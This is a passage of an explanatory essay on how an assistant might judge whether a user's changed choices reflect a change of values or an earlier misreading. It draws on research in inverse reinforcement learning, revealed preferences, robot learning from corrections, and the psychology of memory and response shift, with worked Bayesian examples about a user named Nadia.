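The assistant might instead assume that values rarely change, and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an exact method. They allow the reward function to differ at every time step, which makes the ambiguity worse, because infinitely many sequences of reward functions then reproduce the same behaviour. From all of these they pick one with the fewest switches:

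$$\min_{r} \; \#\{t : r_{t+1} \neq r_t\} \quad \text{subject to } r \text{ reproducing the observed behaviour}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward function at step $t$, and # counts the steps at which it changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain, marks a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats this on the earlier steps. Shehab and colleagues prove that no other solution has fewer switches and that the computation stays manageable as problems grow.

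Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, with a reward function that switched five times. The algorithm found all five switches when it knew the agent's exact action probabilities, and also when it had eight million recorded runs. It found an average of 3.5 switches from one million runs and 1.1 from 200,000. It never found more switches than there were. Shehab and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the method falls back on a simpler explanation when the data are less certain.

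For Nadia, that simpler explanation is that her values never changed, and twenty conflicts a year are too few to rule it out. Under the formula that Shehab and colleagues use for sampling error, at their confidence level of 99.99%, each year's rate has a margin of about 50 percentage points either way. Her true rate of picking work could be from 30% to 100% in the first year and from 0% to 70% in the second. A constant rate of 50% fits both years, so the rule of fewest switches implies no change. She would need 56 conflicts a year, split in the same proportions, for the rule to imply a change. The formula is cautious, and a more sensitive test could require fewer conflicts.

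The preference for "no change" exists before the assistant has seen any data. It has the same effect as a low starting probability for value change, such as the 5% in the earlier example, but nobody has to specify a number. Like belief revision, it makes the assistant more likely to attribute Nadia's objection to a misreading.

The method also assumes a known environment and a fixed choice model, and it counts only changes in the reward function. If Nadia chooses differently once a frightening manager leaves, the algorithm can therefore only record a change in her reward function. One could just as well minimise changes in the choice model and let the reward function vary freely. The frightened Nadia's values would then appear to have changed, however much data the assistant had.

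Assuming that nothing changes can also make predictions worse. In another experiment, Shehab and colleagues let the agent's priorities drift, and replaced the rule of fewest switches with the assumption that every reward function mixes the same few features. They then used what they had learned to predict the agent's behaviour in grids with new obstacles. Their predictions were nearly as good as those made from the true rewards, and better than those of a method that assumed a constant reward function.

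### What prices can reveal

Economists can test for a change of taste without knowing anyone's reward function. Suppose a smoker cuts down after the price of cigarettes rises. If she can no longer afford her old basket of goods, the price alone may explain the change. But if she can still afford it, and could have afforded her new basket before, then she once chose the old basket over the new one and now does the reverse. If she always buys what she likes best, no fixed ranking explains both purchases.

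In *Prices versus Preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013) build on this kind of reasoning by calculating the smallest variation in tastes that would make a set of observed purchases consistent. They use it to examine how much price changes and taste changes each drove changes in tobacco consumption. The study covers Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, according to a blog post about it, *The effect of taxes and information on the demand for smoking*. The researchers also found statistically significant differences between educational groups in how much people were willing to pay for tobacco at the margin.

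This helps distinguish changes in taste from changes in circumstances, because prices are a circumstance that economists can observe. But it gives only the smallest change in taste that could explain the purchases. The actual change may be larger, just as Nadia's values may have changed more often than the minimum number of switches implies. Purchases and prices also don't show why a taste changed. If smokers cut down because they learned that cigarettes were more dangerous than they had thought, the calculation could count that as a change of taste, even though they may have valued their health throughout.

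An assistant could try something similar with overtime pay. If Nadia worked late for £20 an hour last year and refuses £30 this year, a lower reward for working cannot explain the difference. But the test works only if she always picks what she values most, and her choices in the first year already didn't fit that assumption. Unless the assistant can show that the evenings she kept free that year differed in some relevant way, a strict test would imply that her tastes changed back and forth all year. To avoid that, the assistant has to allow for mistakes, and then it needs to know whether she made the same kind of mistakes in both years.

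## Testing a record of choices for a change of values

A calendar can show whether Nadia's choices changed, but not why. Detecting a change is easier than the rule of fewest switches makes it seem. Applying the rule to her two years of evenings reveals no change, but a direct comparison between one rate of picking work and two favours two rates by about 546 to 1 on the same forty choices.

An assistant would rarely have a second full year of evidence by the time Nadia objects. It might instead have seen ten more conflicts since the end of the year on which it based its conclusion, with Nadia choosing work in three of them.

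### Ten more evenings

Call the probability that Nadia picks work her propensity. One hypothesis gives her a single propensity for all thirty conflicts. The other gives her one propensity for the first twenty and a separate one for the last ten. Neither hypothesis fixes the numbers, so the assistant treats every propensity from 0 to 1 as equally likely in advance (a uniform prior) and averages over all of them. If she picks work $w$ times in $n$ conflicts, the average probability of that exact sequence of choices is

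$$\int_0^1 p^w (1-p)^{n-w} \, dp = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{w}}$$

where $p$ is the propensity and $\binom{n}{w}$ is the number of orders in which $w$ work evenings can fall among $n$ conflicts. With a single propensity, the record is 19 work evenings in 30:

$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{no break}) = \frac{1}{31 \times 54{,}627{,}300} = \frac{1}{1{,}693{,}446{,}300}$$

With two propensities, it is 16 in 20 followed by 3 in 10:

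$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{break}) = \frac{1}{21 \times 4{,}845} \times \frac{1}{11 \times 120} = \frac{1}{134{,}303{,}400}$$

Both numbers are tiny because any particular sequence of thirty choices is improbable. The comparison depends on their ratio, the Bayes factor, which is about 12.6 in favour of a break.

To turn this into a probability, the assistant needs a prior probability of change. This example uses 17.5% only as an illustration, because the figure comes from research on everyday preferences after planned events, not on values. The prior odds are 0.175 to 0.825, or 0.212. Multiplying them by 12.6 gives odds of 2.67, or a probability of about 73%. With the more sceptical 5% prior from the earlier example, the same evidence gives about 40%.

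If Nadia had picked work in eight of the ten recent conflicts, the two probabilities would be 1 in 18,407,025 without a break and 1 in 50,363,775 with one. The factor is then 0.37, and the probability of a break falls from 17.5% to about 7%. Results in between say less:

| Work evenings in the last ten | Bayes factor for a break | Probability of a break (prior 17.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.37 | 7% |
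| 6 | 0.77 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 3 | 12.6 | 73% |

Ten evenings can reveal a break more easily than they can rule one out. No result would be stronger evidence against a break than eight out of ten, which matches the first year's rate exactly, but even that shifts the odds by a factor of less than three. The calculation also assumes that the evenings within each period are independent. If five of the seven recent free evenings fell in the week her sister was visiting, they are closer to one observation than to five, and the figure of 12.6 is too high.

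The result depends heavily on the assistant having fixed the date of the break before it looked at the choices. Without a date, the break could fall in any of the 29 gaps between thirty conflicts, so the assistant has to average the Bayes factor over all of them, and the answer then depends on the order of her choices. For example, her four free evenings might come at the 3rd, 8th, 13th and 18th conflicts of the first year, and her three work evenings at the 3rd, 6th and 9th of the recent ten, so that both are spread out evenly. The average factor is then about 2.3, and the probability of a break drops from 73% to 33%. Even if there was a break, the probability that it came at the end of the first year is only about 19%.

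The assistant should not search the record for the most convincing date and then use the factor for that date as if it had chosen the date beforehand. On this record, doing so overstates the evidence more than fivefold. A date is useful only if it comes from outside the record, such as the date of a new job or a birth.

### What a break counts against

A break in Nadia's choices at the end of the year is good evidence against a constant misreading. If she stayed late because overtime paid the rent, and she still needs the money just as much, the assistant was wrong about her reasons, but that mistake doesn't explain why she started going home on time.

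A change in the person's choices is not evidence against a misreading if the cause of the misreading has ended, as it did when the frightening manager left. A run of deadlines that finished in December could mislead the assistant in the same way.

After her bare objection, the probabilities were 69% for a misreading, 17% for a change of values and 14% for a conclusion that is correct and current. This example assumes, again only for illustration, that one misreading in five had a cause that ended with the year. A change of values and a misreading whose cause ended both predict the break, so the odds of each rise by a factor of 12.6 against a misreading whose cause continued and against a correct, current conclusion.

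| Explanation | Before the ten evenings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading, cause still present | 55% | 12% |
| Misreading, cause ended | 14% | 38% |
| Value change | 17% | 47% |
| Correct and current | 14% | 3% |

The odds started at four to one in favour of misreading and are now almost even. If the assistant could rule out ended causes altogether, they would be about three to one in favour of change. So once it has found a break, it should concentrate on finding out whether something other than her values stopped or started at that date, which more evenings of the same sort won't help it do.

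Choices outside the office may help. If Nadia now cares less about her career, this should affect every choice that serves it. She might stop answering email at weekends, let a professional course lapse and take holidays that she used to save up. The end of a manager's deadlines would free her evenings but have little effect on these other choices. This evidence can mislead in both directions. Exhaustion could cause all of these changes without any change in her values, and a narrow change of values (she still wants to advance, but no longer by working late) might show only in her evenings.

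The assistant can also compare choices made under the same conditions. Suppose six of the first year's twenty conflicts fell in weeks without a deadline, as all ten recent ones did. If she picked work in two of those six, compared with three of the ten recent ones, the Bayes factor for a break falls from 12.6 to 0.54, and her choices in weeks without a deadline have hardly changed. If she picked work in five of the six, the factor is 3.9 in favour of a break that the deadlines cannot explain. Neither factor is decisive, because only sixteen evenings are left to compare, but they favour opposite conclusions even though the overall totals are the same in both cases.

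Some early choices may never have fitted the inferred value. In the first year, Nadia may have stayed late to process invoices and skipped a dinner with the head of her department. Somebody who put her career first would be more likely to do the reverse. These choices count against the assistant's conclusion even at the time the assistant drew it, because a change of values in December cannot explain why she skipped a dinner in March.

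### Letting the reward function move

Researchers who study behaviour over time have built methods that let the reward function change. Most of these methods estimate what a person was pursuing at each moment, which is close to the question about Nadia's propensity. The methods differ mainly in the kind of change they allow.

One option is to model the change as gradual, as in Dynamic IRL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that Zoe Ashwood and colleagues introduced in 2022 for animal behaviour. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) describe it as modelling the reward as a smoothly varying mixture of maps, each showing how attractive different places are under one goal. They object that animals seem to switch between distinct strategies, which a smooth mixture represents badly.

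Their own method, PRISM, assumes a fixed set of reward functions and infers which one was in force at each step. A small neural network uses the history so far to assign a probability to each reward function. PRISM then multiplies that probability by the probability that the function gives to the action taken. In a version for Nadia, the network might give even odds to a career function, under which she takes an evening off 20% of the time, and a leisure function, under which she takes one off 70% of the time. If she takes the evening off, the probability that the leisure function was in force is 0.5 × 0.7 divided by (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 78%. PRISM alternates between assigning steps to reward functions and re-estimating each function from the steps assigned to it.

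Sheng and colleagues first tried PRISM on a simulated agent that heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. A hidden counter of past barriers controls the switch from pursuing the goal to giving up, so the agent's current position alone cannot predict it. PRISM's estimates followed the counter and switched sharply after repeated barriers. The researchers then applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark maze for seven hours. When fitted with three reward functions, PRISM found one for seeking water, one for returning to the entrance and one for exploring. It predicted held-out moves better than an earlier switching method.

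Dynamic IRL had already found the same three modes in the same mice. Whether the reward drifts or jumps is therefore partly the researcher's assumption, much like the choice between one propensity and two.

Choosing the number of reward functions is also a problem. On recordings of people steering a robot arm, PRISM's predictions kept improving, without levelling off, as Sheng and colleagues raised the number from two to six. They presented the results for four, because with more than four the segments became too short to interpret and began to pick out small movements of the gripper. An assistant that kept adding reward functions as long as its predictions improved could infer a separate set of values for each kind of evening Nadia has.

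PRISM's "intentions" are closer to what a person wants on one occasion than to a standing priority. A mouse that drinks and then goes home hasn't changed its values, and Nadia could alternate between a work mood and a leisure mood all her life without changing hers. A change of values would look more like a lasting shift in how often she is in each mood, and PRISM on its own does not distinguish such a shift from a passing one. It also needs the complete record before it starts, so it suits a review of last year better than a continuous check.

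Other systems skip the question of what happened and simply trust recent data more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a language model on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies the training loss for each pair by

$$\gamma^{\,T - t - 1}$$

where $T$ is the present, $t$ is when the person gave the judgement, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller $\gamma$ is, the faster old judgements fade.

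For Nadia's thirty conflicts, in the evenly spread order used above, the assistant's conclusion depends on $\gamma$. Without discounting, work's share of her choices is 63%. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the weighted share is 55%, and work still comes first. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, it is 47%, and the assistant concludes that she prefers free time. The assistant does not learn in any of these cases whether it misread the old evenings or they are merely out of date. It would reach the same result if her values had changed or if the deadlines had stopped.

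That may be enough for a system that only has to plan next week. Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on two kinds of data. In one, the preferences came from one scoring model up to a certain date and from another afterwards. In the other, they shifted gradually from one country's survey opinions to another's. When most preferences had flipped shortly before the present, NS-DPO beat methods that ignore time by up to 20 percentage points. When nothing had changed, it did about as well as the standard method. Adding the date to each prompt so that a standard method could use it made no meaningful difference.

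These changes were all simulated, and on one dataset Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the true date of the change, which an assistant would not know. Their theoretical guarantee assumes a known upper limit on the total drift in preferences, but the timing of the drift can be unknown. Halving the guarantee's bound on the loss takes sixteen times as many judgements, compared with four times as many in standard results for fixed preferences.

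### Still learning how to get what she wants

A break may also appear when a person's values stay the same but she gets better at acting on them. Nadia may always have cared more about her free time than her career, but needed practice at climbing before she much enjoyed a free evening. This is a misinference under the earlier definitions, because she already valued free time more when the assistant concluded the opposite.

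Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out what an observer can infer about such a person. Their first kind of learner satisfies only the weak condition that her average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify her favourite option simply by assuming it is the one she chose last. This rule is unreliable at first but becomes more accurate as her choices improve.

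The observer cannot recover how much she prefers the option she chooses, or how she ranks the others. The proof uses a person who always picks the same option. She may value only that option, or she may be indifferent between all of them. Her choice is optimal in both cases, so further observation cannot show which is true. An assistant that sees Nadia settle on keeping her evenings free could know that she prefers this and still not know whether she would give up an evening for a promotion.

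Their second kind of learner reveals more. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her own estimate of what each option is worth, and that estimate gets closer to the truth with experience. She sometimes picks worse options, but less often the worse she thinks they are, so how often she picks each option reveals the whole reward function. If she has tried every option at least once, an observer who knows $\beta$ and counts her choices will get closer and closer to that function, and her early mistakes will affect the result less and less.

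That last result complicates the test with two propensities, because both learning and a change of values can produce 16 out of 20 followed by 3 out of 10. If Nadia is a learner, her whole record converges on one fixed reward function, and the difference between the first twenty evenings and the last ten is partly due to her inexperience. If her values changed, averaging over the whole record mixes two sets of values.

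However, they don't predict the same thing in general. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require a Boltzmann learner's total error to grow more slowly than the number of her choices, so her average error must approach zero. In their example, it halves each time the number of choices quadruples. She should therefore learn mostly while an activity is new to her. Her learning should also follow experience, since in their model she finds out what an option is worth by taking it. Learning is a weak explanation if Nadia reverses her evenings after fifteen years of knowing exactly what both kinds are like, but a strong one if she reverses them two months after moving to a new city.

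An earlier method, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024), infers an agent's reward from how its choices change as it learns. It groups neighbouring stretches of behaviour into bundles, estimates how the agent was choosing in each, and uses the shifts from one bundle to the next to infer the reward. If an agent moves towards something as it learns, it was probably being rewarded for it. By this reasoning, Nadia's drift towards free evenings is evidence that she valued them during the year she spent at work.

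The size of a bundle involves the same trade-off as $\gamma$. Larger bundles contain more data but mix behaviour from different stages. More seriously, Sivakumar and colleagues assume that the reward is fixed and that the agent improves by a known rule in small steps of a known size. Under these assumptions, any drift has to be progress towards a constant goal. They remark that an observer cannot always easily tell whether an agent's way of choosing is fixed. It is at least as hard to tell whether its goal is fixed.

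### When none of the available values fits

Besides looking for a change in the record, the assistant can look for signs that its conclusion was never right. The clearest sign is that none of the conclusions it can reach explains what the person did.

Economists can extend the comparison of a smoker's two baskets to a record of purchases of any length. They use Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy (2025) sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. A record of prices and purchases could have come from someone who always maximised one fixed utility function (economists' term for a reward function) unless the purchases form a contradictory cycle. The smoker's purchases would form such a cycle if she bought basket A when she could have afforded B, B when she could have afforded C, and C when A would have cost her less. The test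 needs no prior and no $\beta$, and a computer can run it quickly on a long record.

An assistant with the right data could run the test on each year separately and then on both years together. If each year passes but the combination fails, no fixed ranking can explain the whole record, which is the result a change of values would produce. A pass is less informative, because many utility functions will usually fit the choices and the theorem doesn't identify which one is the person's. Like the overtime test, this test makes no allowance for mistakes.

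Robotics researchers have a more forgiving test, based on $\beta$. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot represents distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm, so an ordinary learning algorithm infers that she wants it closer to the table.

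Their robot first asks how efficient her push was. It calculates the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount, and compares the two:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2)}$$

Here $u_H$ is her actual push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about, and $k$ is the number of separate forces in a push. The double bars denote how hard each push is. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it more or less straight down, so the two terms would be nearly equal and $\hat{\beta}$ would be large. A mostly sideways push makes $\hat{\beta}$ small. It would be an irrational way to lower the arm, so she was probably trying to do something else. The robot then learns little or nothing from the push.

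To check this, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct a robot arm that was carrying a cup. Each correction concerned the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the tilt of the cup. The researchers then ran the calculation using a model that included only some of these features. $\hat{\beta}$ was significantly higher when the model included the feature being corrected. Without that feature, the estimates were close to zero, even though the correction still changed the features in the model by enough to mislead an ordinary learner.

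*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to full demonstrations of a task. The robot estimates $\beta$ together with the person's goal. If $\beta$ is low for every goal the robot can represent, its set of possible goals is missing something.

For Nadia, the missing feature might be money. If she had to choose between paid routine work and an unpaid networking dinner on twelve evenings, and took the paid work nine times, the best estimate of $\beta$ under the career function would be zero, because that function predicts the dinner. The leisure function would rate the two options equally, since both are work, so no value of $\beta$ would make it predict her choices better than a coin toss. But her choices wouldn't be random, and an assistant that could represent a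 wish for money would predict most of them.

A change of values can also lower $\beta$, so a low $\beta$ does not prove a misreading. If work is worth one unit more than a free evening, the $\beta$ that best fits Nadia's first year is 1.39. If the assistant fits one career function to all thirty conflicts, $\beta$ drops to 0.55, and she seems to have become careless. If it fits the last ten separately, with free time worth one unit more, $\beta$ rises to 0.85. Son and colleagues make a similar observation about training data, where methods that ignore time treat changed preferences as noise. The assistant should estimate $\beta$ within each period as well as across the whole record. If the fit was already poor in the first year, the assistant probably lacked a feature it needed then. If the fit was good in each year and poor only when the years are combined, something changed between them.

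Bobu and colleagues point out a limit that matters more for an assistant than for a robot arm. A person may want something that the system cannot represent, while the goals it can represent still explain her behaviour fairly well. The system then treats the effect of the missing feature as slight noise. This happens more often the more goals a system can represent, and the only remedy Bobu and colleagues see is many more, and more varied, observations. In Nadia's first year, for example, "career first" fits sixteen evenings out of twenty, whether or not career had anything to do with them.

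One could also ask her about the part that is unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. Either she doesn't care how close the cup comes to the laptop, or she does care but was too busy keeping the cup upright to control the distance. They represent this by giving each feature its own $\beta$. The behaviour depends only on that $\beta$ multiplied by the feature's weight, so setting either to zero produces the same behaviour. This is the same problem as with Nadia's wants and pressures, but confined to a single feature.

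Their robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It names the feature it is unsure about in plain language ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. It then learns about that feature from the new demonstrations and about the others from the old ones.

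Merker and colleagues tried this with twelve people and a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations raised a normalised score for the learned reward by 0.021 on average. The score fell slightly when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation (by 0.018) or first acted out what it had learned (by 0.016). The study made the task easy, because participants knew beforehand which four things mattered and the robot always named the right feature. It tested whether a specific question gets a better answer than a vague one, and the small effects suggest that it does.

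An assistant could use the same approach with Nadia. "I can't tell how much the overtime pay mattered" is more useful to her than a chart with "career" at the top. But Merker and colleagues assume that the same reward function produced both the old demonstrations and the new ones. If Nadia's values had changed in between, their method would treat her new choices as better evidence of what she had wanted all along and attribute the old ones to inattention. To avoid that, the assistant has to ask both how much the overtime pay mattered to her last year and how much it matters now.

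## What the person's own account can show

If the assistant asks Nadia how much the overtime pay mattered to her last year, she has to answer from memory. She also relies on memory when she clarifies her objection by saying "I never wanted that", which would mean the assistant misread her, or "I no longer want that", which would mean she has changed. Even if these statements only describe her values and don't help to determine them, they are partly about what she cared about more than a year ago, and people are surprisingly bad at remembering that.

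### How well people remember their old opinions

In *The perception of consistency in attitudes* (1973), the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, students who shared an opinion on busing met in small groups. In each group, another student who was secretly working for the researchers argued skilfully for the other side. Opponents of busing softened, and most supporters turned against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check the answers.

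Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers accurately. Those who had changed their minds recalled opinions close to their new ones, and the original supporters of busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, since the students who had no discussion had just as long to forget.

*Stability and change in political attitudes* (1986), by the political scientist Gregory Markus, uses an American survey that followed about 2,000 people, who were former high school students and their parents. In 1982, interviewers asked them for their current positions on several political issues and the positions they had given in 1973. On most issues, the positions they recalled were more closely related to their 1982 answers than to their actual 1973 answers. The exception was the general scale from liberal to conservative, where they recalled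 their earlier answers better.

Michael Ross proposed in *Relation of implicit theories to the construction of personal histories* (1989) that people partly work out their past views instead of retrieving them from memory. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, summarise his account as two steps. A person first assesses her present state, then applies a theory about whether that kind of state changes. If she thinks of her attitudes as stable, she will judge her old ones to have been similar to her present ones.

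If she expects to have changed, the error can go the other way. In *Getting what you want by revising what you had*, Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who took a study skills course that did little to improve their skills. Afterwards, the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so they seemed to have improved.

A rough formula captures the more common case, in which memory leans towards the present:

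$$x_{\text{recalled}} = (1 - w)\, x_{\text{then}} + w \, x_{\text{now}}$$

Here $x_{\text{then}}$ is the rating a person gave at the time, $x_{\text{now}}$ is the rating she would give today, and $w$ is how strongly her present rating influences her memory of the earlier one. Suppose Nadia rated the importance of her career at 8 out of 10 last year and rates it at 4 today. If $w$ is 0.75, she will remember last year's rating as 5, so a drop of 4 points will seem to her like a drop of only 1.

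It isn't clear how large $w$ would be for values. Busing and most of the issues in Markus's survey are single policies, and many people have only loose opinions about them. Political orientation is broader and more like a value, and people remembered it better. Nadia may well remember that she used to be ambitious but misremember how she weighed a particular evening.

### "Never" is weaker evidence than "no longer"

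The tendency to remember past values as similar to present ones distorts memory only in people whose values have changed, and it makes them look as if they haven't. If Nadia used to put her career first and no longer does, she can sincerely say that she never did, and to the assistant this looks exactly like a misreading.

After the ten extra evenings, misreading and value change were almost equally likely, at 50% and 47%. Suppose that 60% of people whom the assistant misread would say "I never wanted that". If memory were accurate, perhaps 5% of people who had changed would say it too, through carelessness or embarrassment. Nadia's saying it would then multiply the odds by 12, to about 13 to 1 in favour of misreading. But if memory drifts and 40% of people who had changed would say it, the odds would rise only to about 1.6 to 1. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much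 the strength of her statement as evidence depends on a memory error she cannot notice.

"I no longer want that" deserves more weight because it goes against people's tendency to remember their past values as similar to their present ones. In the earlier illustrative figures, half of the people who had changed said "not any more", compared with one in twenty of those who had been misread. With those figures, the same near-even odds become about 9 to 1 in favour of change. The main reason for doubt is the kind of expectation that Conway and Ross studied. If Nadia has just come back from a retreat about work and life, the expectation that people change on retreats may lead her to believe she has changed even if she hasn't.

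"No longer" is also a claim about the present, and people tend to overestimate how settled they are. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson call this *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed over the past ten years or how much they expected to change over the next ten. One set of questions was about basic values, such as achievement and pleasure. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older said they had. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

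These comparisons rest partly on memory, so people may have overstated how much they had changed rather than understated how much they would change. To test this, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the personality change their participants remembered with the change found in a separate survey, which had measured adults' personalities twice, about a decade apart. The amounts were similar, but the check did not cover values.

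Another objection is statistical: people's forecasts can differ from their later reports without anyone suffering an illusion. Suppose half of a group will come to care two points more about their careers and half two points less, and nobody knows which half she is in. Each person's best forecast is no change, but ten years later each will truthfully report a change of two points. The ticket prices are harder to explain this way, since someone who knows her taste could change in any direction has a reason to pay less in advance.

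People who report having changed a lot overall can still forget that they changed their minds on a particular issue. Nadia can know that she has changed a great deal in ten years and still be wrong about what she thought on one issue last spring.

### When the question has changed its meaning

The assistant could avoid relying on Nadia's memory by asking her to rate the importance of her career every January and comparing the answers. But she may mean different things by the same number in different years, which is the response shift mentioned earlier. Health researchers often meet this problem, because people with serious illnesses sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or even improving.

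The term comes from a 1979 education study by Howard and colleagues. After a course meant to make people less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than they had before it, although in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the course had taught participants what dogmatism was, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard afterward.

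The most widely used account, from Sprangers and Schwartz, gives three ways in which this can happen. Vanier and colleagues illustrate each:

- *Recalibration* is a change in a person's internal standard. Somebody with back pain rates it 5 out of 10, then has an attack of kidney pain. She now knows what 10 feels like, and rates the same back pain 3.
- *Reprioritization* is a change in how much each part of a larger whole counts. After a car crash leaves a person with permanent difficulty moving, relationships may matter more to her quality of life than physical ability does.
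- *Reconceptualization* is a change in what the person takes the thing to be. After a depression, she may count exhaustion as part of her mental health, when she used to think of it as physical.

All three could affect Nadia. If she joins a firm where people sleep at their desks, she may lower her career rating from 8 to 6 without caring any less about her career (recalibration). If "career" comes to mean work she is proud of, that is reconceptualization. It also refines her value, which the earlier definitions count as a value change.

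Sprangers and Schwartz define only reprioritization as a change in the person's values. Such a change makes two scores hard to compare, which is a problem for a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment worked, but it may be exactly what the assistant is looking for. If Nadia's overall satisfaction with life rises while her job and her free time stay the same, one explanation is that free time now matters more to her.

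Whether such a change is a fault in the measure therefore depends on what the question was meant to measure. Vanier and colleagues make this precise by separating the observed change, such as the difference between two ratings, from the target change, which is the change in the thing the ratings are supposed to track. Response shift occurs when

$$\psi_1(\text{observed} \mid \text{target}) \neq \psi_2(\text{observed} \mid \text{target}, \text{other variables})$$

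where each $\psi$ (psi) is a probability distribution for the observed change, given whatever stands to the right of the bar. If the change in how much Nadia cares about her career is all one needs to predict the change in her rating, there is no response shift. If it also helps to know that she has moved to the firm with the sleeping colleagues, there is. On this definition, recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization are possible causes of response shift and not response shift itself. When a question asks directly about Nadia's priorities, a change in them is the target change, and a rating that follows it faithfully shows no response shift at all.

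### Asking for the old rating again

Howard and colleagues' remedy was the then-test. Besides asking a person how things are now, researchers ask her to rate the earlier occasion again, looking back. Because she gives both ratings in one sitting, she presumably uses the same standard for both. Two subtractions follow:

$$\text{recalibration} = x_{\text{before}} - x_{\text{then-test}} \qquad \text{adjusted change} = x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{then-test}}$$

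Suppose Nadia rated her career at 8 last year, rates it at 4 now, and, looking back, rates last year at 5. Under the then-test, 3 points of the 4-point drop count as recalibration and only 1 as real change. But the ratings were the same in the memory example, where her priority had really fallen by 4 points and her memory of last year had moved towards the present. The assistant therefore cannot tell from these ratings alone which explanation is right.

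Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list accurate recall among the assumptions of the then-test. They also warn that people may give answers that justify the effort they have put into a treatment or that seem expected. Vanier and colleagues report that researchers disagree on how to treat recall errors. Howard and colleagues wanted to rule them out as a rival explanation. Others regard them as a sign of response shift, since a person who uses the scale differently can't be expected to reproduce her earlier rating.

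A breast cancer study shows how hard the results are to interpret. *Item response theory and factor analysis* (Anota, Bascoul-Mollevi and colleagues, 2014) reports on 381 women at four French hospitals who were asked to re-rate their earlier quality of life at several points after surgery. When they left hospital, the women rated their emotional state before treatment about 5 points better, on a 100-point scale, than they had at the time. Six months after surgery, they re-rated their state at three months, and the new ratings differed significantly from the old ones on 11 of 22 dimensions.

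Anota and colleagues interpret these differences as recalibration. They also found that women with a high quality of life tended to rate it slightly lower in retrospect, while those with a low one tended to rate it higher. One would expect the same pattern from any two imprecise measurements, because people with an unusually high or low first score tend to have a more ordinary second one, so the women's standards could have stayed the same.

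Vignettes rely less on memory. A researcher describes an imaginary person, asks participants to rate her case, and repeats the question months later. For Nadia, the description might be of a woman working late four nights a week to win a promotion. If Nadia's rating of the same woman drops from 9 to 6, Nadia has probably changed how she rates, whether or not she remembers her first answer. Sébille and colleagues add that the method works poorly when the description lies outside a person's own experience, as a description of a concert pianist would for Nadia.

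### Testing whether the answers still fit together

Researchers can also look for response shift in the pattern of people's answers, without asking them to remember anything. They start from a questionnaire with several questions on each topic and assume that a hidden quantity, called a factor, lies behind the answers. In a simplified form, a person's leaning on question $j$ at time $t$ is

$$y^*_{jt} = \lambda_{jt} \, \eta_t + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

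where $\eta_t$ (eta) is the factor, such as how much she cares about her career. The loading $\lambda_{jt}$ (lambda) measures how strongly question $j$ reflects the factor, and the residual $\varepsilon_{jt}$ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects her answer. Thresholds divide the range of leanings into the boxes she can tick, from "not at all" to "very".

The invariance test compares many people's answers at two times, adding restrictions to the model one at a time. Zeldovich, Hahm and colleagues (2023) explain what a worse fit at each step means in *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury*. The examples here are for a questionnaire about careers.

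| Held the same at both times | What a failure suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions belong to which factor | Reconceptualization | "Doing work I am proud of" used to go with the leisure questions and now goes with the career questions. |
| The loadings | Reprioritization | Wanting a promotion says less than it did about how much a person cares about her career. |
| The thresholds | Recalibration | The same level of ambition used to produce "very" and now produces "quite". |

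If the thresholds pass the test, researchers can attribute a change in average scores to a change in the factor itself. A final step holds the spread of the residuals constant, so any change in the spread of scores must also come from the factor. If a values questionnaire passes these steps and the career factor has fallen, that is good evidence that people now care less about their careers.

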